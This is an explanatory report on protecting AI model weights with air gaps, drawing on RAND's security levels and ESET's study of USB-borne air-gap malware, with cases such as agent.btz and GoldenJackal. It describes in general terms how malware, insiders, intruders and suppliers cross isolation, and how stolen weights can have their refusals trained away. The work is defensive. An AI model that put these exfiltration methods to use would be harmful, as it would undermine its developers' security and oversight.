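# Air-gapped networks and the theft of AI model weights: how isolation is crossed and how it is defended

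## What is an air gap, and why put one around AI model weights?

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a protected computer network and less trusted networks such as the internet. According to OPSWAT, a security vendor, air gaps are common around classified government systems and the control systems of industrial plants, where a breach or a stoppage could be catastrophic. Security researchers now propose similar isolation for the weights of the most capable AI models, since the weights are the part of a model most worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, develops this idea.

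### What a thief would get

An AI language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short recipe for combining them, called the architecture. The architecture sets the order of the multiplications and additions, and it exists before training starts. The weights are more or less random at first. During training, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Everything the finished model can do, whether in chemistry, French or programming, comes from the weights.

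Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It also cites a rumour that GPT-4's training text amounted to ten terabytes or more. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words read or written. A thief who has the weights still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, some of which the structure of the weights may reveal.

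A stolen copy is also outside the owner's control. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor what customers ask for, close their accounts, and train the model to decline dangerous requests. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo says that a thief avoids the monitoring by running the model independently and can remove the refusals with further training.

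The owner also cannot undo the theft. The thief copies the file, leaving the original in place, and can make more copies for anyone who asks. By mid-2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Once weights are public, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing, so the argument for isolation applies only to models that their developers have chosen not to publish.

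Rodriguez objected that a better model would be along soon, and asked Nevo how long a stolen one would keep its value. Nevo said that depends on what the defender fears. In competition between countries, the stolen model does lose value over time, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where he would otherwise have been. But if the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a newer model elsewhere doesn't reduce the danger. By that reasoning, the case for isolating a model depends more on how dangerous it is than on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

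Weights are easier to secure than the research behind them. They are bulky, running to terabytes for the largest models, and hardly anyone needs to read them directly, since customers and most staff only need to send inputs and receive outputs. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers have to know it to do their jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder problem. The techniques and know-how that improve AI systems are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people, and some can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper's central remedy is to compartmentalize, so that complete insights are kept in few places and only people with a need to know can reach them. An air gap around the weights would leave much of this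 exposed. Still, a rival who learned the methods would have to pay for the computing and data needed to train a model, an expense that stealing the weights would avoid.

### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other. Under this definition, data can still cross an air gap as long as a person transfers it.

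The word "physical" leaves some doubt about whether the definition covers radio connections. In 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and website certificate issuers agree on common rules, discussed adding "or wirelessly" to Shirey's wording. Josefowitz (2022) replied in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* that nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physical manipulation, which works well as a practical test.

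Several common arrangements fail that test. A firewall filters traffic between two networks according to rules, but the networks stay connected. A virtual network, or VLAN, makes one set of cables and switches behave like several networks, separated only by settings. A sandbox is a restricted environment on a computer for running untrusted programs. *Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual restriction as no access to the file system or the network.

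All of these leave a physical route from the protected side to the outside, and only software keeps it shut. If an administrator misconfigures the software or an attacker finds a flaw in it, the route opens, even to an attacker on another continent. An air gap removes the link, so an attacker has to get a person, an object or a physical signal across.

Companies often use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?*, a page about backups, lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones and describes the first two as more practical to keep up to date but less robust. A company's claim that it air-gaps something therefore means little unless the company also says whether a physical network connection remains.

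A network behind a data diode is a borderline case. NIST's *Data Diode* entry describes a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Depending on which way the diode faces, the network can either receive data or send it, but not both. Since the data moves without anyone carrying it, the network has no air gap in Shirey's sense, though it is far more closed than one behind a firewall. RAND recommends using diodes to send records of activity around the weights to a separate, "otherwise air-gapped" network, where an intruder cannot go back and edit them.

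All this is meant to prevent exfiltration, which *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines in NIST's words as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". A thief must first get something inside, such as a malicious program or an accomplice, and then get the weights out across the gap. A saboteur can stop after the first step, but a thief who has completed it may still have no way to get the weights out.

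### An isolated training site and its crossings

A hypothetical company trains its models in a single building with no network connection to the outside. The machine hall holds the processors and the weights. The transfer station beside it is a controlled room where staff inspect incoming and outgoing files before letting them through. The building has a staff entrance and a loading dock, and power and cooling lines run through its walls. People, goods, files, power and coolant therefore cross the boundary even when everyone follows the rules.

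- **Transfer station, inward.** Training data, new programs and software updates come in here. RAND's benchmark for mid-level security expects production systems to install critical security updates within seven days, and the stricter benchmarks keep that requirement. At a site that follows them, somebody may have to carry in software at a few days' notice.
- **Transfer station, outward.** Researchers need results: test scores, charts, error reports. When a model is finished, the weights themselves may leave by this route, if the company means to serve customers from other machines.
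- **Loading dock.** Processors, disks, cables and cooling equipment arrive, and broken ones go away, some of them having held sensitive data.
- **Staff entrance.** Researchers, technicians, guards and cleaners come and go, with whatever they have in their pockets and their memories.
- **Walls.** Electricity and coolant come in. Heat, noise and stray radio waves go out, whether or not anyone wants them to.

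The transfer station could be much less formal than this. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a trade-press reference page, describes the ordinary practice, in which a user copies the data to a removable device such as a USB drive and carries it over. Even the strictest isolated network that RAND describes lets some information out, though rarely and only after several people have reviewed and approved it. RAND expects training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place inside such a network, much like the imaginary building.

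An air gap limits the crossings between the isolated network and the outside to few enough for people to watch. The site still needs some crossings to do useful work, and an attacker could try to imitate or corrupt any of them.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

How much isolation a site needs depends on who wants to get in, and there is little public evidence about this. RAND relied largely on interviews with 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security; six government security specialists; six prominent security industry figures; four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations; and two specialists in insider threats, the dangers posed by people with authorised access.

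From these interviews and the published literature they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. A vector earned its place if the researchers found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that have never become public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

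- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- non-trivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply-chain attacks, which reach the target through a supplier's product, software or staff
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

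Digital access to air-gapped networks is one of the 38 vectors, categorized under non-trivial access. Another 15 fall under physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Many of these begin with physical entry, a delivery or a person, so disconnecting the network does not prevent them. RAND cautions that heavy investment against one category does not compensate for a gap in another.

The study sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it. Each security level includes every measure from the levels below it.

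| Attacker | Typical members | Level | Where the weights may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Inside the organisation |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | On servers only, never on local devices |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | In a few centrally managed places; an isolated network is one option for staff who work on them directly |
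| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 | In isolated storage with a few managed connections |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they rank highest | SL5 | In a completely isolated network, except for production use |

To decide which measures belong at which level, the researchers scored the feasibility of every attack vector from 1 to 5 for each type of attacker. The score shows roughly how likely it is that a single operation could carry out the attack and would choose to, given the cost and the risk. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security. If a vector involves defeating a particular defence, the experts were to assume the victim had it, so the score for getting into an air-gapped network assumes that there is an air gap.

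An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it is only one of several steps. A high score for crossing an air gap would therefore not necessarily mean that the attacker had stolen the weights. The countermeasure for a vector usually goes into the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that vector, though further rounds of consultation also shaped the levels.

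These scores are only expert judgement. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some answered in words or ranges. RAND set aside claims that an attack was impossible where documented cases contradicted them, and it describes the published figures as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. Opinions converged for OC1 to OC3 but diverged for OC4 and OC5.

Disagreement also varied by subject. There was little dispute about ordinary hacking, but answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and non-trivial access to networks. Side channels (information that equipment leaks unintentionally, for instance through its power use or radio emissions) were among the most disputed subjects. The scores are therefore least reliable on the subjects that matter most for an air-gapped system.

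If the scores are wrong, they may well be too low, because many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts also disagreed widely about the defences. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

This scale introduces isolation gradually, and at SL3 it is optional. Engineers may run any code on the weights if the computer or network has no outside connections and nobody carries electronic storage in or out of the room. This assumes that people cannot take much away in their memories or on paper.

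SL4 requires every copy of the weights to be kept in isolated storage. The protected setup can be one machine or a whole data centre, physically separate from the outside world. It may keep a few defined connections, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave, so it doesn't need an air gap in Shirey's sense.

RAND calls for a completely isolated network only at SL5, and even there it accepts tamper-resistant hardware instead, provided the hardware runs the model and has no means of outputting its weights. Industry would first have to develop such hardware for AI. In mid-2024, RAND judged that no one could yet meet SL5 as a whole, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

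The exception for production use covers the copies of the weights used to answer customers. These copies have to be reachable over the internet, so they cannot sit on a completely isolated network. RAND recommends developing the special hardware for them.

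## How has malware crossed air gaps on removable media?

Nearly all the malware publicly known to target air-gapped networks travels on USB drives, and the person carrying the drive usually doesn't know the malware is there. In the broadest survey, the Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) that attackers had built over about 15 years to reach isolated computers.

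### The four stages of a crossing

Most of these frameworks follow the same steps. The attacker infects a connected computer, a removable drive carries the malware to an isolated machine, the malware runs there, and a drive later carries data out.

Attackers need a foothold on a computer that they can reach over the internet and that somebody uses with drives that later go to the isolated network. ESET could not always establish how attackers got this foothold, but the methods it identified were ordinary: malicious email attachments, links, and worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) on USB drives. Most of these methods fail if staff prepare their drives on a separate computer with no email or web access. In the press release for its study, ESET (2021) advises organisations to keep email off the connected computers, or to handle it in a separate virtual environment.

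When someone plugs a drive into the connected computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. The attacker cannot control when an employee will use that drive to move files to an isolated machine, which could be the same afternoon or never. Disabling the USB ports on the isolated machines stops the malware from crossing this way, and cleaning every drive before it is plugged in may also stop it.

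A rarer type of framework, which ESET calls "offline", does not use a connected computer. These frameworks appear to rely on an operator or collaborator on site who prepares the drive and later retrieves the stolen data from it, so better security on the office network would not stop them.

After the drive is plugged in, the isolated computer still has to run the malware. ESET found three ways this happens. The malware may exploit a flaw in the operating system and run without anyone starting it. A legitimate user may start it unknowingly, for instance by opening a doctored document or software installer. A collaborator may also start it on purpose. Security updates fix known flaws if someone carries them in, and a rule against running programs directly from removable drives stops many attacks that trick users, but a collaborator with physical access is harder to stop.

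In the last stage, the malware collects files and hides them on a drive, and it again depends on staff to carry that drive back to an infected, internet-connected computer, which sends the files to the attacker. At a site where drives go in and never come out, the malware could run for years without delivering anything. In the more capable frameworks, the drive also brings new commands on its next trip in, so the attacker can direct the malware remotely, but only as fast as staff carry drives back and forth.

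### What the 17 frameworks had in common

ESET's researchers debated what to include in their study because "air-gapped malware" had no precise technical definition. They settled on malware that creates a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, whether for commands and replies or only for getting data out. This excludes programs that cause damage without reporting back, but includes Stuxnet, which is best known for sabotage, because it also collected information. The study counts frameworks rather than attacks, so a tool that hit many victims counts the same as one that hit a single embassy.

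All 17 frameworks used USB drives to move data across the gap, targeted Windows, and did some form of spying. ESET found no actual or suspected case of malware crossing the gap by a covert physical signal such as sound or radio. It classes all the attackers as "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled and patient groups that usually work for a state.

The evidence is stronger for some of the 17 frameworks than for others. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists them by name. Researchers attribute seven to particular groups with high confidence and are less certain about the origin of another seven. The remaining three are known only from Vault 7, a set of documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 and attributed to the CIA. ESET has never found a sample of these three, so its account of them relies on the leaked documents.

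Over 75% of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or autorun files on USB drives, either to get into the first isolated machine or to spread to others. (Autorun is a Windows feature that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive.) The share that ran without a user's help is less clear, because sources classify autorun abuse differently. *Jumping the air gap*, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz's conference slides on the ESET study, classes it as something the user triggers unknowingly, whereas SecurityWeek's summary classes it as automated. The user's experience is much the same under either label, since someone who plugs in a drive to fetch a file has not decided to run a program. An administrator can prevent autorun abuse by switching the feature off, but a flaw in how Windows handles shortcuts needs an update from Microsoft, which patched more than ten critical flaws of this kind in the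 decade before the study.

About half of the frameworks worked in one direction only. In these, the component on the isolated machine carried out fixed tasks, usually surveying the machine and copying certain files. Attackers could not update it or change its orders, so they had to decide beforehand what to steal. Most of the two-way frameworks offered only a few commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern or running a program from the drive.

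Several frameworks stayed in use for many years before anyone exposed them. SecurityWeek cites USBStealer, which ESET attributes to a group called Sednit. One sample dates from 2005, but no one described the malware publicly until 2014. Some of these periods are estimates, but long delays are likely because security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send no such reports.

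The same lack of visibility makes it hard to tell when a framework has gone out of use. Most seemed to become inactive soon after their exposure, probably because their operators stopped using them, but the security software on isolated machines may have been too out of date to recognise them.

### agent.btz in US military networks

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) found that a program on a classified military network was trying to send coded messages to its maker. The program, agent.btz, had circulated on the internet for months, and in June it had appeared on the military computers of a NATO government. By October it had reached the network that the Defense and State departments used for secret material and a second network that carried top-secret intelligence. This account comes from Nakashima (2011), *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, a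 *Washington Post* article based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew of the operation.

The program copied itself onto any thumb drive used on an infected computer, and the drive could then pass it to the next computer. To steal anything, however, the program needed instructions from an outside controller, and its attempts to get them led to its discovery.

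The NSA's leadership learned of the breach on Friday 24 October. By the next afternoon, the analysts had built a program that answered agent.btz's signals with an order to shut down, and had tested it successfully on a server they had trucked to another agency. Cleaning up took far longer, because staff had to take infected computers offline and reformat their disks. In November the Defense Department banned thumb drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected, since many relied on the drives to download combat imagery or share reports.

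*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the ban lasted until February 2010 and that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, asked for something as basic as the number of computers on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

The accounts agree that a removable drive brought the program in, but almost nothing else about its arrival is confirmed. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the incident in a 2010 magazine article. Associated Press (2010) quotes him calling it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on a flash drive, which was then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In a talk reported by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS), Lynn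 gave a more ordinary explanation, that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

Nakashima's sources thought a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first infected drive, so the café account is plausible but unconfirmed.

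The popular version of the story, told in We Are The Mighty's *The worst cyber attack in DoD history came from a USB drive*, starts in a car park. The car park does not appear in Nakashima's reporting or in the passages of Lynn's article that Shachtman quotes, so that detail should be treated as unconfirmed.

Sources also disagree about whether anyone aimed agent.btz at the US military. Officers who had worked on the clean-up told Shachtman they doubted that a hostile government was behind it. The program was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "very low" risk in 2007, which seemed an odd choice for an intelligence agency. Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat but repeated that it was tied to a foreign intelligence service, and declined to say how he knew. Former officials told Nakashima of evidence that Russians had a role in developing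 it, but some doubted that Russia's spy service had created it to get into US military computers. Russia called the accusation groundless.

Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, an excerpt from a longer article, mentions a 2016 report by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security that attributed agent.btz to one or more Russian groups. Even if that attribution is correct, it does not establish whether they meant the program for the networks it infected. The excerpt also includes a former airman's recollection that colleagues bought flash drives in Afghan markets and that enemies of the US began supplying local vendors with infected ones. This single account does not identify the drive that started the outbreak.

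Officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence that the program ever reached its controller or delivered any secret documents, but an officer quoted by Shachtman said it was unclear how much the program had collected and whether any of it got out. Shachtman also reports that the two classified networks had only very limited connections to the public internet. Such limited connections would have made theft difficult, but their existence means the networks may not have been air-gapped in the strict sense.

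At least the first three stages succeeded on a very large scale. If the doubters are right about the origin, the malware that got into a top-secret network ranks near the bottom of RAND's scale, among untargeted mass attacks. It spread mostly because staff moved drives between networks.

### GoldenJackal against an embassy and a European government body

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that has targeted governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia since at least 2019. The security company Kaspersky first described it publicly in 2023. A year later, ESET's *Mind the (air) gap* described two more sets of the group's tools. ESET does not attribute the group to any country, though one phrase in the code is weak evidence that the developers speak Russian.

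The older toolset appeared in August 2019 at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. Its three main parts were a tool that delivered programs to isolated computers by USB drive, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer), and a file collector. ESET reconstructs the attack roughly as follows.

1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copies itself to any drive that someone plugs in.
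2. A user plugs the drive into an isolated computer and opens what appears to be a folder, which starts the malware. It saves a description of the isolated computer to the drive.
3. The drive returns to the connected computer. The malware there sends the description to the attackers' server and receives programs to run on the isolated machine.
4. The drive goes in again, and the new programs run. As ESET's researcher Porolli explains in ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), no one has to click on anything this time, because the delivery tool is already running.
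5. The drive comes out with files on it, and the collector on the connected computer sends them to the attackers.

If the file-copying program arrived at the fourth step, embassy staff had to make two round trips with a drive before any document could leave. A rule against bringing drives back out would have stopped the attack at the third step, before the attackers learned anything about the isolated machine.

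ESET inferred parts of this sequence. It does not know how the attackers infected the first computer. It never saw the worm that put the malware on the drives, and the folder disguise is based on its assumption that this worm resembled one the group used later. It also never saw the program that copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. But it found the collector on a connected computer, taking files from USB drives and sending them out, so another program must have put the files on the drives.

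The second toolset was found at a national government organisation in an EU country, which the group attacked repeatedly between May 2022 and March 2024. This time the attackers divided the work among the infected computers. Some collected and sorted material, others passed files and commands around the network, and others sent the results out through ordinary email and cloud storage services. One program discarded emails from a long list of senders, many of them newsletters and press offices. ESET infers from the list that the attackers had been active for some time.

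ESET says that GoldenJackal designed both toolsets to get into air-gapped systems, but the evidence is stronger for the toolset used against the embassy. ESET notes that the group built that toolset's delivery tool specifically for isolated machines. It did not do so for the newer toolset's component that spread programs and retrieved files by USB drive, although that component could have served the same purpose.

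### Campaigns reported since 2025

More recent reports describe much the same methods but say less about the victims. In August 2025 IBM's security researchers found a USB worm called SnakeDisk, which they link to a Chinese-aligned group known as Hive0154 or Mustang Panda. IBM's *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, lance une porte dérobée Toneshell mise à jour* reports that the worm runs only on devices with a public internet address in Thailand, and that it installs a backdoor other campaigns have used against Thai targets. IBM infers from the use of USB drives and the choice of country that the group may be trying to get into isolated government networks, but it does not report a confirmed crossing. A computer with no internet connection has no public address to check, so the worm presumably runs on connected computers and relies on what it leaves on the drive to reach isolated ones.

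The North Korean group APT37 appears to have gone further in building tools to cross air gaps. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One of the group's tools uses removable drives to pass commands in and data out. Another hides the files on a drive and leaves malicious shortcuts with the same names, which start the infection when the next user clicks on one. Park attributes the campaign to APT37 with high confidence, and the tools leave little doubt that the group wants to reach isolated machines, but he names no air-gapped organisation that it got into. The lure was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, so he suggests that the target may have been an individual interested in North Korean views.

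Malware of this kind can also spread to organisations its operators did not target. Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon* describes an earlier case, also involving Mustang Panda, here called Camaro Dragon. An employee of a European hospital attended a conference in Asia and shared his presentation with a colleague by USB drive. The drive picked up the malware, which spread to the hospital's computers when he returned. The report does not say that the hospital had an air gap, but the case shows how a drive can connect two organisations that have no other link. An AI researcher who shares slides at a conference could bring malware back in the same way.

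### From office computers to a training cluster

The recorded cases can't show how likely an attack on an isolated network is to succeed, because nobody has published a count of failed attempts. The record also omits successes that nobody noticed and, if RAND's experts are right, most of the best-resourced state attacks. The cases are good evidence that the USB route works, but weaker evidence that attackers use no other, since a method that left no trace on a monitored office computer would be much less likely to be recorded.

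All of this malware targeted Windows, probably because embassies and ministries keep their documents on office computers, most of which run Windows. AI training clusters generally run Linux, where a malicious Windows shortcut or autorun file does nothing. That protects an AI company against leftover malware like agent.btz, but less so against an attacker who has chosen the company as a target. ESET concluded that GoldenJackal had compiled at least two of its tools for individual victims, and a group willing to do that could also build tools for a specific Linux cluster.

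Some machines around the cluster, including staff workstations and the computers at the transfer station, may well run Windows. An attacker who gets malicious code into a software package that the site brings in doesn't need to trick anyone into opening a file, because someone there will run the package as part of their job.

File size makes a much bigger difference, because these tools were built to steal documents. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* reports ESET's finding that a framework discovered in 2020 gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files. The collector GoldenJackal used against an embassy looked mainly for office documents, PDFs, images and archives changed in the previous week. One of the group's later tools skipped files over 20 megabytes unless their names contained a word such as "login" or "key". A one-terabyte file of model weights is 50,000 times that limit.

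The 20-megabyte limit was a design choice, and someone stealing model weights would set a higher one. The harder constraint is free space on the drive, because these frameworks hide data on drives that employees are carrying for other reasons. Few such drives have a terabyte free, and an employee might notice if one suddenly filled up. The malware could split the file into pieces and send them out over many trips, but each piece would depend on somebody bringing an infected drive back to an infected computer. An accomplice with their own large drive would avoid most of these difficulties.

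The attacker may also need more control than many of these tools provided. A one-way framework can copy every recent PDF even if the attacker knows nothing about the machine. To find the right version of the weights in an unfamiliar cluster, where the files may be spread over many storage machines, the attacker probably needs either inside knowledge or several rounds of commands and replies.

However, much of what is worth stealing at an AI company is small. Passwords, design documents, research notes and descriptions of a model's architecture fit easily on any drive, and these tools have been collecting files like them for years. Encryption keys also fit easily, and the embassy collector searched for file types that commonly hold them. If a company keeps encrypted backups of its weights outside the isolated network, a thief who can get a backup needs only the key from inside, which is perhaps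 a few kilobytes.

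## How do people and suppliers open a way into an isolated site?

An air gap keeps out attackers who have to come in over a network. An employee who works directly on the weights and a technician who comes to replace a cooling pump both work on the protected side. Either can carry something into or out of the building without a network connection.

Such a person counts as an insider if they misuse their access, are tricked into misusing it, or make a mistake. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. Participants in a later study of AI research secrets by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. That rating concerns secrets a person can pass on in conversation. Terabytes of weights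 are harder to take away, though an insider could still give away a password or an encryption key.

### How many people can a company trust?

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo illustrates the insider risk with a hypothetical company where 50 employees have full read access to the weights. If the chief executive is 98% confident that each of them would never steal the weights, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. That leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak, and Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people that well.

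The 98% is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often AI researchers steal weights. The calculation also treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's, but it still shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of people. With ten people and the same confidence in each, the chance of a leak falls to about 18%.

An air gap can help by shortening the list of people who can reach the weights, but that list may be longer than the company thinks. RAND's experts described "break glass" access, which lets certain people override the normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Operations staff or the legal department may hold this access, which can include every relevant encryption key. RAND is particularly concerned about it because some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack.

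### Persuasion, payment and threats

Some insiders act for money. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI has called the most damaging spy in its history, claimed that his motive was purely financial, although RAND notes that people who knew him suggested other motives. Ana Montes spied for Cuba out of conviction. According to Rodriguez and Harris, she had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice when Cuban intelligence noticed her open criticism of American policy in Central America and contacted her. She agreed to help, and from 1985 to 2001 she passed on secrets from inside the US intelligence community, including the identities of undercover officers in Cuba.

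Extortion uses a threat instead of a reward. RAND cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. States have the most leverage of this kind, but even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives.

A threat can also grow out of a friendly relationship. The employee does a small favour that breaks a rule nobody takes seriously, then a slightly larger one, and eventually the other person threatens to report it all. Nevo advises employees to be cautious about small exceptions, because a minor breach can look very different once a foreign intelligence agency turns out to be involved. Employers can reduce the risk by letting people admit a small breach early without losing their jobs, which leaves less to threaten them with.

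The employee may never learn who is behind the approach. A competent intelligence service tells a story that fits the values the employee already has. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive may believe they are helping a journalist, and someone who fears AI is moving too fast may believe a leak will slow it down. Others may not realise they are doing anything wrong, for instance if a supposed vendor pays them to try a new product. Nevo thinks that companies instead imagine a stranger offering millions to someone who must then decide whether to betray their values.

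The disguise also protects the recruiter, because an employee who reports the approach may be naming a person or organisation that does not exist. Training staff to refuse foreign spies is of limited use when they may not recognise the recruiter as one. They can more easily recognise the request itself, in which an outsider asks for files, access or an exception to a rule.

A more patient attacker can get its own candidate hired at the target. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby while he was a student at Cambridge and directed him towards the most sensitive parts of the British government. He rose to a senior post in MI6, the foreign intelligence service (RAND places him in MI5, the domestic one). Training a candidate is expensive, but many employers look for similar qualities, so a state can prepare people before it has chosen a target. Nevo could not say how common this is, because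 both sides prefer not to discuss the cases.

Outsiders can also put pressure on the organisation as a whole. An investor or funder may use its position to push for a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access, perhaps by having the company adopt that institution's software. RAND cites the US Justice Department's accusation that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei used its ordinary business with American companies to steal trade secrets. The targeted company's leaders may also knowingly agree to provide access, sometimes in secret. Staff at the transfer station cannot stop either kind of access, because it has the required approvals.

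### Getting into the building

Someone with physical access to a computer can usually get the information on it, even when the disk is encrypted. According to RAND, an intruder can leave something behind that captures the password when a legitimate user next logs in. Almost 12% of the more than 20,000 US data breaches that government bodies have made public involved some physical element, although RAND warns that the underlying source may define "physical" differently.

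Support staff are an obvious disguise because they go everywhere and few people know them. At the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded typing, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Cleaners have a reason to be in the room with a sensitive computer even if they aren't allowed to use it. A site that vets its researchers but not its cleaning contractor therefore leaves much of the risk in place.

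An attacker can also leave a device on site for someone else to plug in. RAND's best-known example, the drive that brought agent.btz into US military networks, depends on an unconfirmed story that the drive was left in a car park. RAND also cites several cases in which USB sticks or similar devices infected US nuclear power plants.

USB cables are harder to guard against than USB sticks because few people are suspicious of a cable. Nevo describes a $180 commercial product that looks like an ordinary cable but contains a hidden chip with a radio, though he had seen no reports of its use in a real attack. If someone plugged one into an isolated computer, the radio would break the air gap, and the attacker would not have to wait for anyone to carry data out. A computer that ignores unapproved devices, or raises an alarm when one appears, protects more reliably than asking people to be careful.

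A site's security equipment may itself be vulnerable. Activists broke into Verkada security cameras and could watch live and archived footage. They did not use this access for a burglary, but RAND points out that such access could reveal blind spots or let intruders switch cameras off. Isolating a computer network does little to protect it if the cameras and locks around it depend on an internet service.

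Some attackers use force. At a data facility in Chicago, robbers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND considers a military takeover well within a state's abilities, but likely to provoke serious retaliation. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent when a state seizes a data centre on its own territory.

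### What arrives already trusted

Isolated sites are exposed to supply-chain attacks because they cannot make everything they need. The site approves the goods that come in through its loading dock and transfer station, and inspection may find nothing wrong because the goods did come from the supplier.

The Swiss company Crypto AG is the classic case of a compromised supplier. Governments bought its cipher machines to protect secret messages, unaware that the CIA and German intelligence owned the company and had weakened the encryption. According to RAND, this gave the two agencies classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Checking that a machine was a genuine Crypto AG product would not have revealed the weakness. RAND also mentions claims that China has tampered with hardware for American companies' servers, but treats these as allegations.

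Firmware, the software built into a device to run its basic functions, is hard for a buyer to inspect. A breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte revealed firmware flaws that put millions of data-centre servers at risk. An attacker still has to exploit such a flaw, but a site can hardly reject a server for a flaw it does not know about.

An attack through a software update can reach many organisations at once. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in the updates of a widely used software product. According to Rodriguez and Harris, about 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for further intrusion. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks, then contacted the attackers' servers for instructions. By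 one estimate, the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access.

An isolated network would have fared better because the malware could not have contacted its servers, and human operators directed all 200 intrusions by hand. Staff who carried in updates promptly would still have carried in the malicious one, and the usual check that the file came from SolarWinds would not have warned them. But to succeed against an air gap, the attackers would have needed a program that could act without further orders, or another way to communicate with the malware.

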